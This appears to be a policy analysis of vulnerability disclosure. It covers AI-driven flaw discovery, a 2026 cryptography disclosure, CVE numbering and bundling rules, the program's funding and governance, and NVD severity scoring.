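A yearly review looks slow now that so many people search with AI. Under the rediscovery formula used earlier for disclosure deadlines, there is a 63% chance that someone else finds a flaw before its first review if other finders turn up once a year on average, and a 98% chance if they turn up every 90 days on average. It therefore makes sense to keep a flaw secret for a much shorter time than it did in 2017, except for the few flaws that are very hard to find.

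| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Manufacturers, and open-source stewards in part | Makers of the affected products | Nobody, as a general rule |
| Which flaws | Those already used in attacks | All flaws in their own products | |
| First report due | 24 hours | 48 hours | |
| Who receives it | A national response team and ENISA | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Any agency the finder chooses |

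### A weakness in cryptography that no vendor can patch

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that each had discovered, while testing unreleased models, that some of the cryptography used on the internet is weaker than experts had believed. Ordinary coordinated disclosure doesn't fit this problem. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they affect every program that uses the same algorithms, and no single maintainer can repair them. The remedy is to move to different algorithms, which for most organizations means the "post-quantum" standards that NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years over their own move and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

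The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, dates the private talks to the summer. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They also withheld the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check their statement that they reported promptly. They have not announced a deadline for publishing the withheld details.

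On 2 December, ONCD (the White House's cyber office), the NSA, and CISA made the first official statement about the discoveries, saying that they posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance also told operators to remove several encryption methods not approved for government use. Operators could follow this advice without knowing which algorithm was weak, because the remedy was the same whichever it was. Withholding details therefore did them less harm than it would with an ordinary software flaw, where they need to know which product to update.

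It caused more trouble for everyone else. Two days before the government's warning, Anthropic had published unrelated research on possible weaknesses in the new post-quantum algorithms, and many people confused the two. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) calls the disclosure "messy and confusing" and describes online fears that banks would be vulnerable within days. Experts quoted in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, still fell sharply.

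The joint statement ruled out any effect on the new standards, which answered some of these fears, but it would have helped more on 2 December. Officials can withhold technical details from a warning and still tell people which systems are safe, and they had months to agree on the wording.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published research. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Washington had limited what even a close ally could say to reassure its own public. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms, and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

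### The NSA's request for a pause

The NSA also asked the companies to stop looking. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, according to VandeHei, who was unsure whether every company had agreed. A Reuters report carried as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cited two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused the work, Anthropic since October. The report also said the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limits on what paying customers can do with AI in this field, and a requirement that it get a first look at significant findings. The last proposal would make voluntary notice mandatory. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

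Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on cryptography, reasons that nobody can count on such discoveries staying inside one country or a few laboratories. People trust an algorithm because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the article in their statement. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast the next day that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

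One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap also holds for cryptography, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. A theft could erase the whole lead at once, so a short pause while the companies secure their results is defensible, but a long one gives up the chance to find the next weakness first. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

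### What governments can do with a report

Governments can reach people whom vendors can't. A national agency can call the operator of a power grid directly, order other departments to install a patch, and ask internet providers to trace the owners of exposed machines. Some governments can also change those machines directly. In April 2021, the FBI got a court's permission to remove back doors that attackers had left on hundreds of privately owned Microsoft Exchange servers in the United States, although it did not patch the flaws the attackers had used. The December warning prompted Google and Mozilla to speed up their move to newer encryption, according to Geo News.

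A government's help is most useful when attackers are already exploiting a flaw or when fixing it involves thousands of organizations. It is much less useful for an ordinary unpatched flaw that nobody is exploiting, because the government has no fix to give operators. Reporting such a flaw early mostly increases the number of people who could leak or exploit it.

More than 50 security experts made a similar argument in an open letter about the draft Cyber Resilience Act in October 2023. They asked the EU to ban intelligence agencies from using the reports, and to count the reporting time only from when a fix or workaround was public. The final law kept the 24-hour limit and left out the ban. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* calls the resulting collection of unfixed flaws "an extraordinary target". If in any year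 ENISA and each of the 27 national teams had a 1% chance (an invented rate) of a break-in that exposed reports, the chance of at least one would be about 25%.

The EU law limits the damage in two ways. Manufacturers only have to report flaws that at least one attacker already knows about, and the early reports describe the flaw only in general terms. General descriptions offer less protection than they did when legislators wrote the law, since Chainguard used an AI model to find the PHP flaw in one evening from only a hint. On balance, the EU's narrow duty still seems reasonable, while China requires reports of the flaws that are most useful to spies and least useful to operators.

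Early access for one government also gives others a reason to demand the same. European banks use the same algorithms as American ones, and one of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the US classified it. Companies that sell in several countries already face more than one such demand. If attackers exploit a flaw in a product that a company makes in China and sells in Europe, the company must report it to Chinese and European authorities within two days, probably before it has a patch.

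## Giving each flaw an identifier

A company that warns its customers, its distributors and two governments about one flaw needs an identifier that all of them will recognize. In the Fernpack example, a CNA reserved the identifier on 10 April and published the matching record on 19 May, the day the fix came out. The CVE Program has rules for both steps, but they leave CNAs much freedom to decide what counts as one flaw. In 2026 the program's board moved to limit that freedom after a CNA defended putting several flaws under a single identifier.

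### Who assigns the identifier

Each CNA has a *scope*, a published statement of which flaws it assigns identifiers to. A vendor's scope usually covers its own products, and a research company's covers the flaws it finds in products outside any other CNA's scope. *Roots* recruit and supervise the CNAs, and *top-level roots* such as MITRE supervise the roots. The OpenJS Foundation (2026), for example, assigns identifiers to flaws in the JavaScript projects it hosts, with Red Hat as its root. The password-manager company Passbolt became a CNA in December, with ENISA as its root.

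The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August. The CNA with the best-fitting scope, usually the vendor, gets the first chance to assign a flaw an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a root has to judge whether the flaw is real. If it is, the root has up to 72 more hours to get another CNA to assign the identifier. That CNA is often a *CNA of last resort*, one with a broader scope than the others, such as MITRE. Because a CNA of last resort can get many requests, it may skip some of the usual work, such as warning the vendor. The OpenJS Foundation's CNA will close from 18 December to 4 January, so its projects may need this fallback soon.

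Fernpack's two volunteers are not a CNA, but the CERT Coordination Center is one for the flaws it helps coordinate, so its staff could reserve the identifier while the flaw was still secret. Once a CNA makes an identifier public, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. The CVE Program calls identifiers that people use publicly before their records exist "reserved but public", and has a web form for reporting them.

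Two CNAs can still accidentally assign different identifiers to the same flaw, which is more likely when many people search the same code with similar AI tools. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* from September 2025, CNAs were testing a "claiming dibs" system, in which a CNA signals that it plans to assign an identifier to a flaw. Under the 2026 rules, CNAs are also to ask whether the finder has already requested an identifier elsewhere.

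The program is also preparing a pilot for AI organizations that find flaws in large numbers and want to become CNAs. The rules don't change for them, so vendors that are CNAs will still get the first chance to number flaws in their own products. On 19 August, the board asked a small group to review how the pilot should handle duplicates and credit, according to the CVE Program's minutes.

### What a record contains

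This is a shortened record for the Fernpack flaw. The rules recommend starting made-up identifiers with "CVE-1900-" so nobody mistakes them for real ones.

| Field | Fernpack's record | Do the rules require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-1900-1042 | Yes |
| Affected product | Fernpack | Yes |
| Affected versions | 3.0 to 4.2.0 | Recommended |
| Fixed version | 4.2.1 | Recommended |
| Type of flaw | Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | Yes, though a CNA that doesn't know it yet can add it later |
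| Description | Fernpack does not check the length in a file's header, so a crafted file can make it write past the end of its memory. | Yes |
| Public reference | The project's security advisory of 19 May | Yes |
| Severity score | High | No |
| Credit | The finder's name and her AI tool | No |

"CWE-787" comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of flaw types.

The rules bar CNAs from crediting people or tools in the description, and the separate credit field is optional. This is one reason so few records mention AI. The year in an identifier doesn't reliably show when a flaw became public, because it can be the year the CNA reserved the identifier.

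The backup appliance contains Fernpack's code, so its maker has to use Fernpack's identifier in its own advisory. The rules forbid a second identifier for the same code in another product. One record can therefore cover a flaw in a single program or in hundreds of products.

### Disputes and rejected identifiers

A finder who thinks a CNA was wrong to refuse an identifier should first try to settle the dispute with the CNA, and can then appeal. MITRE, as top-level root, made the final decision in a dispute over how curl handles a name that starts with a dot. Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*, writes that this was curl's first dispute since it became a CNA, and that it had published 57 vulnerabilities in that time. The ruling came 134 days after MITRE first contacted the project. The delay didn't harm users, because curl had already fixed the bug.

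Stenberg opposed an identifier because each one makes security teams around the world check their systems and install updates. His team privately calls such unlikely risks "lower than LOW" and doesn't give them identifiers. Under the rules, a CNA that can't reach a clear decision should assign an identifier, but curl's team had clearly decided against one, which the rules allow.

A CNA can *reject* a record it has published, for example because the flaw turned out not to exist or already had an identifier, but it must give a reason. It must also reject any identifier it reserved but never used. If people still disagree about a published record, the CNA can mark it "disputed" and explain why. CNAs can also merge several identifiers into one or split one into several.

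### How numbering policy changes the count

The main test for separate identifiers is whether two flaws are *independently fixable*, meaning that a developer could repair one without repairing the other. If the false length in a Fernpack file makes a counter overflow, and only this overflow lets the program write past its memory, the overflow and the write count as one flaw. If a CNA can't tell whether two flaws are independently fixable, it should use one identifier.

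CNAs have never applied the test evenly. *VDB Woes* (Jericho, 2026) describes an identifier from 2006 that covers what another database lists as 66 flaws. In 2018, the program gave three identifiers to one function in one product. Databases also disagree about incomplete repairs. Some keep the original identifier until the flaw is completely fixed, while others add a new one for the second patch, and the 2026 rules allow either approach.

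The Linux kernel's developers assign identifiers more freely than those of any other large project. Before February 2024, Linux distributors such as Red Hat assigned most kernel identifiers, a few hundred a year. Now a small team of kernel developers reads the fixes that go into the stable versions and assigns an identifier to every fixed flaw that might affect security. Unfixed flaws normally don't get one, although the CVE Program's rules recommend assigning identifiers whether or not a fix exists.

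Many of the resulting records describe flaws in drivers that a given computer never loads. But the records list the affected source files, so operators who build their own kernels can filter out the irrelevant ones automatically. Most operators use a distributor's kernel and depend on the distributor to do this.

The 45 findings that curl received from OSS Scanner in November roughly show how much the choice of policy matters. They get five identifiers under curl's policy. Under a policy like the kernel's, which can also cover ordinary bugs, they could have received as many as 41, although some of the bugs presumably could not have affected security.

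For years, Mozilla's Firefox advisories have grouped memory errors under shared identifiers, with titles such as "Memory safety bugs fixed in Firefox", which lowers the number of CVE records. In April, Mozilla credited Claude Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the flaws fixed in Firefox 150. If Mozilla grouped them in the usual way, they added far fewer than 271 records to the year's total. A fair comparison of Firefox with the kernel would therefore have to count fixes rather than CVE records.

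### Several flaws under one identifier

On 5 August the CVE Program's board discussed a CNA that was grouping several vulnerabilities in single records, a practice called *bundling*. The CNA, which the minutes do not name, argued that bundling was a more efficient way to handle the growing number of flaws it faced. Board members objected that security tools depend on identifying each vulnerability separately.

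Large updates put pressure on publishers. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, notes that Microsoft's October update fixed 1,411 flaws. A company fixing that many at once has to work out which versions each flaw affects, what type it is and whether it is separate from the others. Customers will install the same update regardless, so a publisher may reasonably wonder who benefits from this work.

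Suppose a company that makes network routers releases version 8.1 of their software, which fixes 200 flaws found by AI, ten of them critical. An operator owns 300 of the routers, all running version 8.0. The table uses three assumptions: the company takes 15 minutes to write a record, an outside database takes ten minutes to add severity and product data to it, and a record that bundles several flaws gets the rating of the worst one.

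| | One record | 200 records |
|---|---|---|
| Time to write the records | 15 minutes | 50 hours |
| Time to enrich them | 10 minutes | 33 hours |
| Alerts from the operator's scanner | 300 | 60,000 |
| Added to the year's CVE count | 1 | 200 |
| Share of the records rated critical | 100% | 5% |
| Share exploited, if attackers use one flaw | 100% | 0.5% |

An operator who can install version 8.1 that evening is better off with the single record, because installing the update is all they have to do, and a scanner that lists 60,000 alerts makes that harder to see.

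An operator who has to wait for a maintenance window is much worse off when all 200 flaws share one record. Suppose attackers start using one of the flaws, in the router's web-based settings page. If that flaw has its own record, a warning can identify it, and the operator can switch the page off until the update. If the warning covers all 200, the operator doesn't know what to switch off. A security company may also label a filter that blocks only this attack with the shared identifier, leading customers to think they are protected against the other 199 flaws.

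Older versions cause a worse problem. Suppose the company copies 180 of the 200 fixes into version 7.9 for customers who can't move to version 8. A single record has to list 7.9 as either affected or fixed. Scanners will keep raising alarms about 180 flaws that are gone if the record says "affected", and will miss the 20 that remain if it says "fixed".

Separate identifiers are the better choice because software can group 200 records under "install version 8.1", but it can't split one record into 200 if the details were never recorded. The 60,000 alerts are partly due to how the scanner displays them, and it could show one line per router instead. Publishers can also save some of their 50 hours through automation. The rules let software generate the description from the other fields, and curl gets a new identifier with a single automated request. People will still need time to decide which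 flaws are separate.

### From "should" to "must"

The CVE rules recommend but do not require that a CNA give separate vulnerabilities different identifiers, because they use the word "SHOULD" instead of "MUST". Most users of CVE data probably assume the rule is stricter. The board put the latest version of the rules to a vote at the same August meeting where it discussed bundling, and that version kept "SHOULD".

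Eight days after those rules took effect, the board decided to revise them. According to the CVE Program's minutes for 2 September, staff would go through every provision on separate identifiers, change "SHOULD" to "MUST" where it applied, and open a one-week vote. They would also draw up escalating steps against CNAs that don't comply, from a notice and retraining to stronger penalties and possible removal from the program. The program released the minutes on 9 October without reporting an outcome, and it is unclear whether the change has passed.

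If the rules have changed, old records that bundle several flaws may still remain. The board asked staff to review the known bundled records, but the rules forbid applying changes to records already published. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) can choose to split those records themselves. In August, board members had discussed a milder remedy, which was to add a note to each bundled record that would not discourage anyone from installing the fix.

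The board can already revoke a CNA's status for serious or repeated violations. That threat is credible against a small CNA but much less so against a large vendor. If the board removed a company that repairs a thousand flaws a month, a CNA of last resort would have to assign identifiers to those flaws with less knowledge of the products. The earlier steps, particularly retraining and public messages about what the rules require, will probably matter more.

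A stricter rule could also backfire. Assigning an identifier is only a "SHOULD", and the planned change covers how many identifiers a CNA uses, not whether it uses any. A vendor that has to choose between 200 records and none might repair some flaws quietly, leaving operators with even less information than a bundled record provides. In guidance updated on 25 August, CISA already describes the CVE list as incomplete and tells US agencies to repair flaws missing from it, according to *Policy Pulse*. The board could reduce the risk by requiring identifiers for flaws that customers must act on, and by giving busy CNAs tools to write records faster.

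### CISA's "Quality Era"

CISA published a broader plan for the CVE program in September, *Establishing a Quality Era Framework*. In it, the agency argues that the program has finished a period of growth and now has to make its data more reliable. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the plan's four dimensions of quality and some of its proposed measures.

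| Dimension | Possible measures |
|---|---|
| Governance | How fast the program makes decisions; conflicts of interest found and resolved |
| Participation | Number and variety of active CNAs |
| Data infrastructure | How often the systems are available; how well their automated interfaces perform |
| Record content | Share of records that meet set criteria; how often CNAs correct records after publication |

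The framework sets no targets or deadlines for any of these measures, and some could reward the wrong behavior. A CNA that never corrects its mistakes would score well on the last one, and a record that bundles several flaws could meet every completeness criterion unless the criteria require a separate identifier for each flaw.

In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, Starks (2026) interviewed experts who supported the plan's aims but doubted parts of it. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said that many of the proposed measurements could be made today but nobody publishes the results. Without current figures, CISA will have trouble showing that quality has improved. Brian Fox of the software company Sonatype said he would believe in a "Quality Era" when he saw better data and better decisions based on it.

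Tom Alrich objected more specifically that the program's most important problem was the "huge and growing percentage" of new records without a machine-readable software identifier, and that nothing in the paper would affect it. The rules require a record to identify an affected product, but an ordinary name is enough. One scanner may list Fernpack as "fernpack", another may list it as "libfernpack", and a third may match it to an unrelated program. A standard identifier, such as the package URL "pkg:generic/fernpack@4.2.0", lets software match the record to an installed copy without guessing.

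Alrich has a stake in the matter because he leads a group that is extending package URLs to commercial software, but he is right that the gap is serious. The NVD used to fill in many missing product names afterwards, but it has its own backlog, and a record that scanners can't match doesn't help people who rely on scanning. The CNA usually knows exactly which product it means when it writes the record, so adding the identifier then is much easier than having someone else work it out later. The board could make this a "MUST" as well, at least for open-source packages that already have a standard identifier.

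## Funding and governing the identifier system

The CVE Program's board can tighten the numbering rules only while the program has funding. CISA funds it through a contract with MITRE, which came within hours of expiring in April 2025. The funding now looks much safer, but people still disagree about who should control the program, and its budget may not keep up with the number of records.

### The funding scare of April 2025

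On Tuesday 15 April 2025, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum warned the board that the contract for CVE and several related programs would expire the next day. His letter, which apparently leaked, predicted damage to vulnerability databases, security tools and "all manner of critical infrastructure", according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). CISA at first confirmed in a statement quoted by ThreatDown that the contract would lapse, but late that night it exercised an option in the contract to extend it by 11 months.

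CISA announced the extension on Wednesday morning. A few hours earlier, several board members had announced the CVE Foundation, a non-profit they wanted to take over the program, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*. CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* reported that they had been planning it for a year, so the letter explains the timing of their announcement but not why they wanted a change.

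If the contract had lapsed, the CVE website and its existing records would have stayed online, but MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity that it would have stopped adding new ones. Vendors would have kept fixing flaws and publishing their own advisories. CNAs could have used identifiers they had already reserved, and VulnCheck reserved blocks of identifiers as a precaution.

The damage would have grown each day, because many scanners and databases get their information about new flaws from CVE records. A month's gap would have left out about 3,900 flaws at 2025's average pace, and would leave out about 17,000 at November 2026's pace. Security teams would have had to watch many other sources, and Matt Tait of the security firm Corellium expected them to misjudge which updates were urgent.

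CISA could have prevented this by exercising an option already in the contract. Several people close to the program told KrebsOnSecurity that its budget had been settled at the last minute before. This time the delay caused more alarm because CISA was cutting contracts and expected to lose staff.

The extension didn't undo all the harm. Casey Ellis, founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, told Lyons of The Register that the episode had reduced confidence in CVE, and that several foreign agencies and some vendors had already signaled they would step in. Ellis worried that they would create competing standards.

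### A safer contract with secret terms

The 11 months were due to end in March 2026. On 21 January, the board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March" and that operations were planned well past that month, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. Sources told CSO Online that the program appeared to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a board member who co-founded the CVE Foundation, said the program used to compete with other projects for whatever money was left over.

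In August, CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said the program was financially sound, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Outsiders have little way to verify this. An anonymous source close to the program called the agreement that funds it "a mystery contract with a mystery number". One board member asked for the contract at several meetings, and MITRE refused each time, citing legal protections. A public-records request was also still unanswered in March.

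Because the funding details are secret, the board can vote for stricter numbering rules without knowing whether there is money to enforce them. MITRE has the final say over operations. A protected budget line is still part of one agency's budget, so a later administration or Congress could cut it.

The new contract weakened the case for an immediate takeover, and Allor told CSO Online that the CVE Foundation was reconsidering its plans.

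### An attempt to write CISA's role into law

A law could make the arrangement harder to undo. In June, DiMolfetta reported in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026) that lawmakers planned to add such a provision to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Representatives Ramirez and Whitesides introduced it as Amendment 812.

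Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member who used to work on vulnerability response at CISA, describes the text in a post for runZero (2026).

| | Now | Under Amendment 812 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the program | MITRE, with CISA as sponsor | CISA |
| Board | 21 members and 3 liaisons | At most 15 members |
| Who picks the members | CISA has no power of appointment | Up to 7 permanent seats for CISA, NIST and top-level roots; CISA's director appoints the rest |
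| Removing a member | Under the board's own rules | CISA's director, only for causes such as neglect of duty |
| Money | Paid year to year | Does not expire at the end of the year; foreign contributions allowed |
| Planning | No legal requirement | A 10-year plan for CVE and the NVD |

Beardsley likes the idea of a board with real authority, which he would use to demand better descriptions and more machine-readable data. But CISA's director would appoint a majority of the board, at least eight members when all 15 seats are filled. The director would have to consider recommendations from Congress, industry and others, and choose at least five of the first appointees from the existing board. These limits would make it harder to pack the board with loyalists, but one US official would still have more control than any has today.

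In August, CISA officials warned against rules that would limit the program's ability to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). That worry is reasonable, because the board decided to revise its latest numbering rules eight days after they took effect, and Congress could not correct a statute nearly as fast.

The amendment has made little visible progress. The House Rules Committee cleared it for debate on 29 June, but the next day the full House voted down the rule that set the terms of debate, so nobody voted on the amendment. The House passed a defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212, according to The Record's *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes*. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists more than 300 floor amendments, none of them about the CVE Program. The amendment did not get its own vote in that debate,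 but the House could have added its text through the rule, which the list would not show.

The list does include a related measure, which the House adopted. It would bar the Defense Department from contracting with providers that give entities in "countries of concern" advance notice of vulnerabilities. Companies that obey China's 48-hour reporting rule could lose Pentagon business.

The Senate's draft did not mention CVE when Beardsley wrote, and the bill stalled there in July over an unrelated dispute. Because the two chambers must agree on a final text, supporters have another chance to add the amendment. DiMolfetta reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) that industry groups were still pressing Congress on 2 November to use the bill to renew a different cybersecurity law. CISA's role in the program still depended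 on a contract at that point.

### How the alternatives number a flaw

The CVE Foundation wanted to move the existing program, with its identifiers and CNAs, to a new owner. The numbering scheme would stay the same, so Fernpack's flaw would still be CVE-1900-1042, and most users would notice no difference.

ENISA runs the EU's vulnerability database and gives each entry its own number. A 2022 EU law called for the database, before the funding scare, but it opened to the public a month after the scare. Each entry also lists the flaw's other names, including any CVE identifier, so a scanner can match numbers that refer to the same flaw. Most entries come from the CVE list, so the database would lose its main source of new entries if CVE stopped. ENISA could still number flaws that European response teams reported to it.

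GCVE, from Luxembourg's Computer Incident Response Center, is more decentralized than the CVE Program. Every organization that joins gets a number and includes it in the identifiers it issues. It decides what gets an identifier, without asking a central authority for permission or for a block of identifiers. The number 0 stands for the CVE Program, so software can convert any CVE identifier to a GCVE one by changing the prefix.

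This is how the Fernpack flaw might look in each system, with invented numbers:

| System | Identifier | How it connects to CVE |
|---|---|---|
| CVE, under CISA or the CVE Foundation | CVE-1900-1042 | |
| EU vulnerability database | EUVD-1900-2087 | The entry lists the CVE identifier as another name |
| GCVE, if the flaw has a CVE identifier | GCVE-0-1900-1042 | Same number after the prefix |
| GCVE, if member 77 numbers the flaw itself | GCVE-77-1900-0003 | Somebody has to add a link |

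ENISA told CSO Online that it remains committed to the CVE Program. But some Europeans don't want to depend on a system the US government funds, and there are reportedly discussions about amending the Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an ENISA identifier instead of CVE. Such an amendment could matter more than the database, because manufacturers can ignore a second identifier until they need it for legal reports.

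### One sponsor, many donors or many registries

| | One government sponsor | International non-profit | Linked registries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | One decision can stop the money | Can survive the loss of a donor, but must keep raising money | The others continue if one closes |
| Neutrality | The sponsor has the most influence | Depends on who pays and who sits on the board | No single owner, though each registry has its own interests |
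| Speed | One set of rules, which can be slow to change | Free of one government's budget cycle, but members must agree | Each registry can assign at once; matching comes later |
| Risk of conflicting identifiers | Low | Low if it takes over the existing list, high if it competes with it | High |

Supporters of government sponsorship see the CVE list as a public service, like weather data. Everyone benefits whether or not they pay, so voluntary contributions will tend to fall short. CISA argues that it is accountable to the American people, while private organizations have conflicts of interest and may put shareholders ahead of national security. Beardsley notes that other countries readily cooperate with NASA and with NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, though both are openly part of the US government.

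CISA's point about shareholders applies to a non-profit only indirectly, through the companies that would probably fund it. The board would face a conflict if it wanted to penalize a vendor for putting 200 flaws under one identifier and that vendor supplied a tenth of the budget. A public sponsor avoids this conflict but leaves the system heavily dependent on one agency acting in time, as the events of April 2025 showed.

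The CVE Foundation's founders said that relying on a single government raised doubts about the program's sustainability and neutrality. In a message quoted in *CVE program averts swift end* (Coopersmith, 2025), Brian Behlendorf, who helped start the Apache web server project, proposed funding the program through a "Redundant Array of Independent Donors". The name is a play on RAID, which stores data across several disks so that it survives if one fails.

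Suppose ten donors each pay a tenth of the budget, and each has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten leave is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one leaves is 65%, and the chance that three or more leave is 7%. The program would almost never face a sudden shutdown, but it would often have a budget shortfall. In practice the donors' decisions would not be independent, because a recession could hit all of them, and each might hope that the others would pay.

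ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet domain names, is a precedent for moving a shared system out of US government control. Its contract with the US government ended in 2016. It can fund itself because it collects fees on domain names, but CVE has no such income.

A reader of KrebsOnSecurity suggested charging companies for each CVE. Raising $40 million from the roughly 124,000 records likely in 2026 would require a fee of about $320 per record. At that rate, the Linux kernel's developers would have owed about $740,000 for the first half of the year. A vendor with 200 flaws could pay $64,000 for separate identifiers or $320 for a single one, so the fee would reward the bundling that the board is trying to stop. A membership fee based on company size would be safer.

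Linked registries offer the best protection against a shutdown, because no single government or company can turn all of them off. They also help when one authority is slow. MITRE took months to rule on curl's disputed bug, while under GCVE a willing member could have assigned it a number the same day. But MITRE decided against assigning one. If finders can take a rejected bug to other registries, one will probably accept it, and security teams will have another entry to check.

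Two identifiers for one flaw do little harm if the registries link them. Records that divide flaws differently are much harder to link. If one registry assigns 200 identifiers for a router update and another assigns one, all 200 link to the same record, and the links can't supply the detail missing from that record.

Registries need fewer links if they share a reference. Twenty registries that all link to CVE need 20 sets of links. If CVE stopped, they could need a set for each pair, or 190 sets. Linked registries therefore work best while CVE is running.

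The best option is probably to keep one main list and spread the cost of running it. Several governments could contribute to the existing program, as Amendment 812 would allow, and get seats on its board in return. According to Beardsley, the current board has no foreign government representatives. GCVE and the EU database could then serve as backups that keep numbering urgent flaws during an interruption. The United States would still have the most influence, and some Europeans would object. But disputes over who controls the list do less daily damage than several incompatible lists, because most people who use a CVE identifier only need it to mean the same thing to everyone.

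Beardsley fears that putting CVE explicitly under the US government could push other countries to build their own systems and undo 25 years of work toward a common one. Congress could reduce that risk by reserving seats for foreign governments. Amendment 812 lists foreign officials among the groups that the rotating members should represent, which is a start, but CISA's director would choose those members.

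### Whether the money grows with the work

Secure funding means the program will continue, but its budget and staff might not grow with the number of records. Amendment 812 would let CISA keep unspent money, which would help with planning but provide no new funding. CISA has also had cuts to its own budget and staff.

The last public figure is about $40 million, which KrebsOnSecurity found in a federal spending database for 2024. It is a rough guide because the contract also covers related programs and the award may not match one year's spending. The table shows what would happen if that amount stayed fixed. It assumes that one record in a thousand leads to a dispute that takes MITRE 20 hours, someone spends five minutes checking each record, and a person works 1,800 hours a year.

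| | 2025 | 2026, at November's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 47,801 | about 124,000 |
| Budget per record | $837 | $323 |
| People needed for disputes | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| People needed to check every record | 2.2 | 5.7 |

The budget per record falls by more than 60%, but under these assumptions the program needs only four or five more people, because CNAs write most of the records and software publishes them. Much of the extra work therefore falls on vendors and volunteers. At $250,000 each, the additional staff would cost a little over $1 million a year, or about 3% of $40 million.

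These estimates leave out some expensive work, such as replacing old software, recruiting and training CNAs, and persuading large vendors to follow stricter rules. A five-minute check would catch a missing product name but would rarely reveal that a record combines several flaws. Even so, the program could probably afford many of the improvements that board members want if someone made them a priority. The board can't easily press for this without seeing the contract. When a dispute drags on, board members can't tell whether MITRE has too few people or has assigned them to other work.

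## Adding severity and product data to each record

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) added a severity score and a product name to Fernpack's CVE record a week after the record became public. Adding this data is called *enrichment*. The NVD used to enrich nearly every record, but it fell far behind in early 2024 and never caught up. In April 2026, NIST, which runs the NVD, stopped trying to enrich them all.

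### The score, the flaw type and the product name

The NVD's software copies each new CVE record within about an hour. Analysts at a NIST contractor then add a severity score, a flaw type, product names and links. Adding the scores and product names takes up about 80% of their time, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

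The scores follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the analyst answers eight questions. One asks whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable program. If it can't, each of the other seven answers becomes a number, and the score is

impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place (10 at most)

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

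exploitability = 8.22 × *V* × *X* × *P* × *U*

*C*, *I* and *A* measure how far an attacker can read data, change it or make it unavailable. Each is 0.56 for a high impact, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none. *V* is 0.85 if the attack works over the internet and 0.55 if it has to start on the machine itself. *X* is 0.77 for an easy attack and 0.44 for a hard one. *P* is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account. *U* is 0.85 if the attack needs no help from a user and 0.62 if it does, such as when someone has to open a file.

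| What happens with the Fernpack flaw | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person opens a downloaded file, and the program crashes | 3.60 | 1.83 | 5.5 (medium) |
| A person opens a downloaded file, and the attacker can run commands | 5.87 | 1.83 | 7.8 (high) |
| A mail server unpacks an attachment by itself, and the attacker can run commands | 5.87 | 3.89 | 9.8 (critical) |

An analyst who has only the public description could defend any of these scores. To test how much this matters, the Inspector General had three security specialists score a random sample of flaws, with two scoring each flaw. They gave identical answers for only 8 of the 69 flaws they completed, or 12%. This was a strict test, because two people can disagree on one answer and still reach nearly the same score. NIST replied that its own analysts train for several months and that it double-checks every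 score. The test shows that the standard leaves a lot of room for judgment, but it doesn't show that NVD scores are unreliable, since none of the scorers worked for the NVD.

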